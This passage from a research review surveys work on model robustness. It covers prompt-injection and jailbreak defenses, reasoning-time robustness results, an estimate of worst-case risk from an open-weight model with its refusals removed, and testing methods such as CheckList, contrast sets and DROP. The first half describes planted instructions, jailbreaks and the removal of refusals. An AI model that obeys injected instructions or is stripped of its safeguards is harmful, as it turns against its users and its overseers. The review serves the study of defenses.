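The main difficulty is an attacker who adapts to a particular defense. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, claims robustness only against attacks written without reference to the defended model. It also tests a program that improves attacks by trial and error, but in most cases the program never found a first successful attack to learn from. The paper does not count this as a success for the defense, since a stronger search might have found a working attack, and it calls robustness to adaptive attacks an open question.

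Training on more injection attacks doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that it left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. The triggers paper gives a reason to take this warning seriously, since a single phrase that works on thousands of inputs is only one weakness.

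Variety in the training data seems to matter more. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divided tasks into goals and constraints in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*. They found that existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, and that adding such examples made models follow the instruction hierarchy better, including on realistic tasks absent from training.

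Developers can also limit the damage with ordinary software around the model. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a system of six cooperating agents and cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. The defenses included signed messages between agents, filters on what passes between them and limits on the tools each agent may use. The tool limits completely stopped agents from gaining powers outside their role. But this was only one system, and a 4.2% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

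### Reasoning as a defense

Wallace was also a co-author of two OpenAI papers about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) starts from the observation that earlier safety training showed models many labeled answers but never the rules behind them. The new method teaches the rules directly:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
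2. They put the relevant safety rules into its system message, collect its reasoning and answers, and delete the rules from the record.
3. They train the model on these records, so that it learns to recall and apply rules that it can no longer see.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can read the rules scores the answers.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model, trained this way, beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training) and at answering harmless requests. Testing both matters because a model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, as an example of a harmless question.

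The second paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), tests whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack even without training against attacks. The researchers varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a planted instruction to reply "42", the attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer. The same happened with instructions planted in web pages. In another experiment, forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The researchers then tried each successful attack at the other levels.

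| Reasoning level | Attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest, but attackers needed about the same number of attempts at each of the middle three. Longer reasoning also did little against requests for information that has both harmless and harmful uses, which attackers could usually word to look innocent. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, which longer reasoning can't clarify.

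Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but that it made models less robust when the reasoning itself was exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. These results suggest that extra reasoning can supplement training against attacks but is a poor replacement for it.

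### When the attacker has the whole model

None of these defenses is secure if attackers can download a model and retrain it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss for anyone to download, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with skilled staff and at least $1 million for computing.

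The altered model scored below OpenAI's o3 model on three of the company's own biology tests and one point above it on a fourth. It was about level with o3 on outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a rival open model with web browsing. It also scored below o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger threshold in both fields, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

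The comparison with open rivals was cautious because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those models, and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The worst-case estimate is less reliable because it depends on the training methods of August 2025. If someone later finds a better method, OpenAI can't recall models that people have already downloaded.

### Other influences on Wallace

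The instruction hierarchy paper cites the triggers paper twice, both times as earlier work on generating attacks automatically. These citations credit it for a limited part of the project. The project's attacks came from a language model trained with reinforcement learning, not from a gradient search over words, and the idea of levels of authority came from operating systems.

Dan Klein, Wallace's adviser at Berkeley, has at least as good a claim as Singh to have influenced this work. The training data for the instruction hierarchy relied on context distillation, in which a model answers with extra instructions in view and then learns to give the same answers without them. Wallace and colleagues credit the technique to two earlier papers, one of them by Charlie Snell, Klein and Ruiqi Zhong. The second and third steps of deliberative alignment follow the same pattern.

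Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking proposed defenses, is another likely influence. In 2021 he published a paper with Wallace, Wallace's other Berkeley adviser, Dawn Song, and others on extracting memorized training text from GPT-2. Zaremba and colleagues open their paper by quoting Carlini on research into adversarial examples: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Guo and colleagues, who thank Wallace for feedback, cite a 2025 paper that Carlini co-wrote as a precedent for training an attacker against their finished model.

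Wallace was interested in misleading inputs before he worked with Singh. In 2018, he and Shi Feng published work with Jordan Boyd-Graber on how language models behave when most of a question is missing.

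## Written tests, edited test sets and counts of training data

The search for universal triggers is automatic, but it needs a model's gradients and doesn't show which ordinary skills the model lacks. In CheckList, people do the search, using a method that *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted from software engineering, where behavioral tests check a program's output without examining its code.

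Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses in ordinary test scores. A model can score well by exploiting quirks that the test shares with its training data, as the newsgroup classifier did. Developers also can't tell from a single accuracy figure what to repair.

### How CheckList works

A tester fills in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation, coping with typos, or working out who did what to whom. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten and expect users to add their own. The columns are three types of test:

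- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output.
- A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction.

The last two types compare a model's outputs with each other, so they work on text that nobody has labeled, such as customers' tweets.

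Testers write templates to produce many examples at once. One template for testing programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative is "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]". With four negations, five verbs and ten things, it produces 200 sentences. A language model can suggest words for the gaps. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa's suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked" and "regret". The tester then sorts them into positive and negative.

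Ribeiro and colleagues used the negation template only for a minimum functionality test, which Google's commercial service failed on 76.4% of the sentences. The same template can supply the other two types. Here is how a model that ignores the word "didn't" would do:

| Test type | Example | Correct behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | Negative | Fails |
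| Invariance | Change "food" to "flight" | Same prediction | Passes |
| Directional expectation | Change "didn't love" to "loved" | More positive score | Fails |

The model passes the invariance test because it makes the same mistake both times.

### What the tests found

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates, in percent.

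| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end ("...would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Changed opinion ("I used to hate this airline, although now I like it.") | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Swapping one place name for another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
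| Adding an insult makes the score more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The research models mostly did better than the commercial ones, although the companies advertised their services for social media and the research models had learned only from film reviews. BERT's results also show that an ordinary test can miss many errors. It correctly classified 91.5% of the film reviews containing a negation but failed 84.8% of the sentences with a negation at the end.

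These figures don't estimate how often the services fail in normal use. Ribeiro and colleagues chose tests with high failure rates for their published table, and all the sentences from one template can fail for the same reason.

A test of a reading model exposed a gender bias. The model read short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and answered the question "Who is a doctor?" It wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases where the woman was the doctor, but wrongly chose the woman in only 3.2% of cases where the man was. For "secretary" the bias was reversed, and the model wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%. The model had scored 93.2 out of 100 on SQuAD, the reading test it was trained for.

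Ribeiro and colleagues then checked whether CheckList helps other people. A Microsoft team spent about five hours testing its own service, which already had special tests for negation. The team came up with about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs. There was no comparison group, so some of the bugs might have turned up in any five hours of concentrated testing.

In the second study, eighteen people with experience of language software spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. One group worked unaided, another received the list of abilities, and a third received both the list and the template tools. The averages per person were as follows.

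| | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full set of tools wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs. Most of the gain in bugs came from the list alone, so knowing what to test seems to have mattered more than producing examples quickly. With six people in each group, the small difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the seriousness of the bugs they found, but a new rater gave nearly the same totals.

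### Language models that write tests

People still had to think of the tests. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a system that uses a language model for part of this work. The user starts a topic, the language model proposes tests, and the user keeps and organizes the valid ones. The language model uses this feedback to propose better tests. When the user has found enough bugs, developers retrain the tested model on them and the user starts again.

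The second round is necessary because a model may learn the corrected examples but not the general skill, or may lose another skill in the process. According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), AdaTest made users 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs and helped them fix bugs without introducing new ones. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version, AdaTest++, which gave auditors a tree of topics and let them mark a result "Not sure". In one example, an auditor had collected six tests about sanitation workers, and the model had failed four by wrongly treating such jobs as negative.

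Red-teaming with language models automates most of this process. In February 2022, three months before AdaTest appeared at the ACL conference, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write questions for a chatbot and a classifier flag offensive replies. This method can test the chatbot on far more questions than a person could read, but it finds only the failures that the classifier recognizes. AdaTest is slower, but its user can notice kinds of errors that nobody had thought to define. Neither project is likely to have inspired the other, because they appeared so close together.

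AdaTest builds more clearly on CheckList. Ribeiro worked on both, and NLP Summit's announcement of his talk *Adaptive Testing of NLP models* calls CheckList the previous state of the art and says its biggest barriers were human effort and creativity. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) used AdaTest's code and thanks Lundberg for help with it. Ribeiro co-wrote that paper and the one on AdaTest++, so they continue his own work and are weak evidence of wider influence.

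Other researchers cite CheckList too. *AutoTestForge* (2025), on automated testing of language software, and *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026), which argues for developing AI around tests, list both CheckList and AdaTest in their references. Both papers share CheckList's aim, but these are bare citations.

### DROP and contrast sets

CheckList's examples are deliberately easy, but Singh had earlier worked on *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a test that was hard for the models of its day. *DROP* contains 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, mostly on American football games and history. A typical question requires finding several facts and then counting, sorting, adding or subtracting. In one passage, a painting sold for $16.3 million, above an estimate of $12 million, and the reader has to give the difference. An older reading program, BiDAF, answered "$16.3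 million" because it could only copy words from the passage.

To keep the questions hard, Dua and colleagues ran BiDAF in the background while crowd workers wrote, and the workers could submit only questions that BiDAF got wrong. The researchers scored answers by F1, which here measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. An answer with the wrong number scores zero.

The best existing system scored 32.7%, and a new model by Dua and colleagues, which could count, add and subtract, scored 47.0%. Human experts scored 96.4%. Within months, *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) introduced a model called MTMSN, which later scored 79.9% in tests by Gardner and others.

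Developers later used DROP to test large language models. OpenAI reported 64.1% for GPT-3.5 and 80.9% for GPT-4 in 2023, and DeepSeek reported 91.6% for V3 in December 2024. V3's score is about five points below that of the human experts, and some of that gap may reflect ambiguous questions. DROP therefore probably no longer separates the strongest models well.

A high score on DROP can also come from shortcuts. "2" is the most common answer to questions that begin "How many", and questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the passage. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, looked for such shortcuts in DROP and nine other datasets. Experts made small edits to test examples, usually so that the right answer changed. In one example, the task is to label an argument as for or against a claim. The argument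 is that school uniforms emphasize the social divisions they are supposed to remove. The right answer is "against" when the claim is that schools should require uniforms, and "for" when the claim is edited to say that schools should ban them.

An ordinary adversarial example changes the input but not the right answer, so it detects models that are too sensitive to changes, while a contrast set detects models that are not sensitive enough. Although DROP was written using a model, Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets without one, because edits aimed at one model's mistakes may reveal little about another's.

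A set contains an original example and its edited versions, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every example right. Gardner and colleagues measured the following scores, in percent. The measures differ between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Statements about pairs of photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
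| Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Arguments for and against claims | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

To check whether the edits had made the questions harder, some of the researchers answered examples that others had written for four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on film reviews and 1.2 on arguments, but by 6.8 on a reading test called Quoref, where the model's score fell by 15.1. Added difficulty may therefore explain part of the model's drop on some datasets.

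They did not run this check on DROP, where scores fell the most. Some DROP edits added a step of reasoning, but MTMSN scored 67.5% on those and only 47.3% on edits that changed the order of events, so the extra steps were not its main problem.

Contrast sets can reveal a shortcut but can't prove that a model has none, since nobody can write every possible edit. They are fairly quick to write, at one to three minutes per example for most of the datasets. It is hard to say how much of the idea was Singh's, because Gardner led the project and the other 25 authors, including Singh, Dua and Wallace, are listed alphabetically.

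### Counting numbers in the training data

Two years after the work on contrast sets, which are used to find shortcuts by changing the test, Singh's group looked for shortcuts in the training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model does arithmetic better with numbers that appear more often in its training data. A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24.

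Most companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models. All three had trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text. They counted every whole number of fewer than seven digits in it, and how often numbers and units of time appeared within five words of each other. They then had the models multiply and add, using common numbers below 100 as the first number and 1 to 50 as the second. The main measure was

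gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

The results for GPT-J, with frequency counted for the first number alone, were as follows.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Multiplication: accuracy | Multiplication: gap | Addition: accuracy | Addition: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 18.0 points | 1.6% | 8.4 points |
| 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
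| 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 points | 88.6% | 16.4 points |

GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. The gap between common and rare terms was even larger, at 89.9 points with two examples in the prompt, when the researchers counted how often the first number appeared near the correct answer in the training data. The gap disappeared when the model converted decades to years with eight examples. Accuracy on that task was 99.6%, perhaps because the model only had to add a zero.

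A correlation like this doesn't show that GPT-J had memorized its answers. Common numbers may also be easier, since round numbers such as 10 and 50 are both frequent and simple to multiply. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times, so the model had plenty of chances to learn about them. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that other factors may be involved. They cite two earlier experiments, by Kassner and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, that controlled a model's training data and found that frequency affected whether it learned particular facts or verb forms. Those experiments support a causal effect of frequency in general but don't show how much of the arithmetic gap it explains.

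Later researchers tested the idea by changing the questions, which doesn't require access to training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems, into templates. They filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times to make 50 versions of the test, then ran 25 models on them. Most models did worse than on the original questions, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Adding a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%.

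One possible reason is that the original questions had leaked into training data. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, so even then not every model had this fault. Mirzadeh and colleagues also stress how much each model's score varied between versions, by more than 12 points for one Gemma model. But each version had only 100 questions, and for a model that gets about 80% right, chance alone could produce a spread that large across 50 versions, so the lower averages are better evidence than the variation.

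Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. They cite the Irvine study by Razeghi and colleagues, one of many they mention, in support of this explanation, and say their own work builds on such findings. The explanation has become much less plausible because AI has now helped produce computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

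### Humanity's First Exam

The strongest models still make mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions, and the researchers tested 18 models on them repeatedly.

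The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve at least one version in every family, so they were capable but unreliable. Image questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with them than with text questions.

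Some of this fall comes from arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The stricter score is still more useful to someone who wants to automate a task and can't check every result.

The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. DROP used BiDAF in a similar way, but Gardner and colleagues avoided choosing examples that a model got wrong when they built contrast sets.

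The consistency score follows the same principle as the one for contrast sets, and the several versions of a simple question resemble the output of a CheckList template. But Kelly and colleagues cite neither CheckList nor contrast sets when they discuss earlier tests that use variants. They cite *GSM-Symbolic* and two other papers. The similarities therefore do not show that either method influenced the exam. The pretraining study has an indirect link to the exam, because Kelly and colleagues cite Mirzadeh and colleagues, who credit the study.
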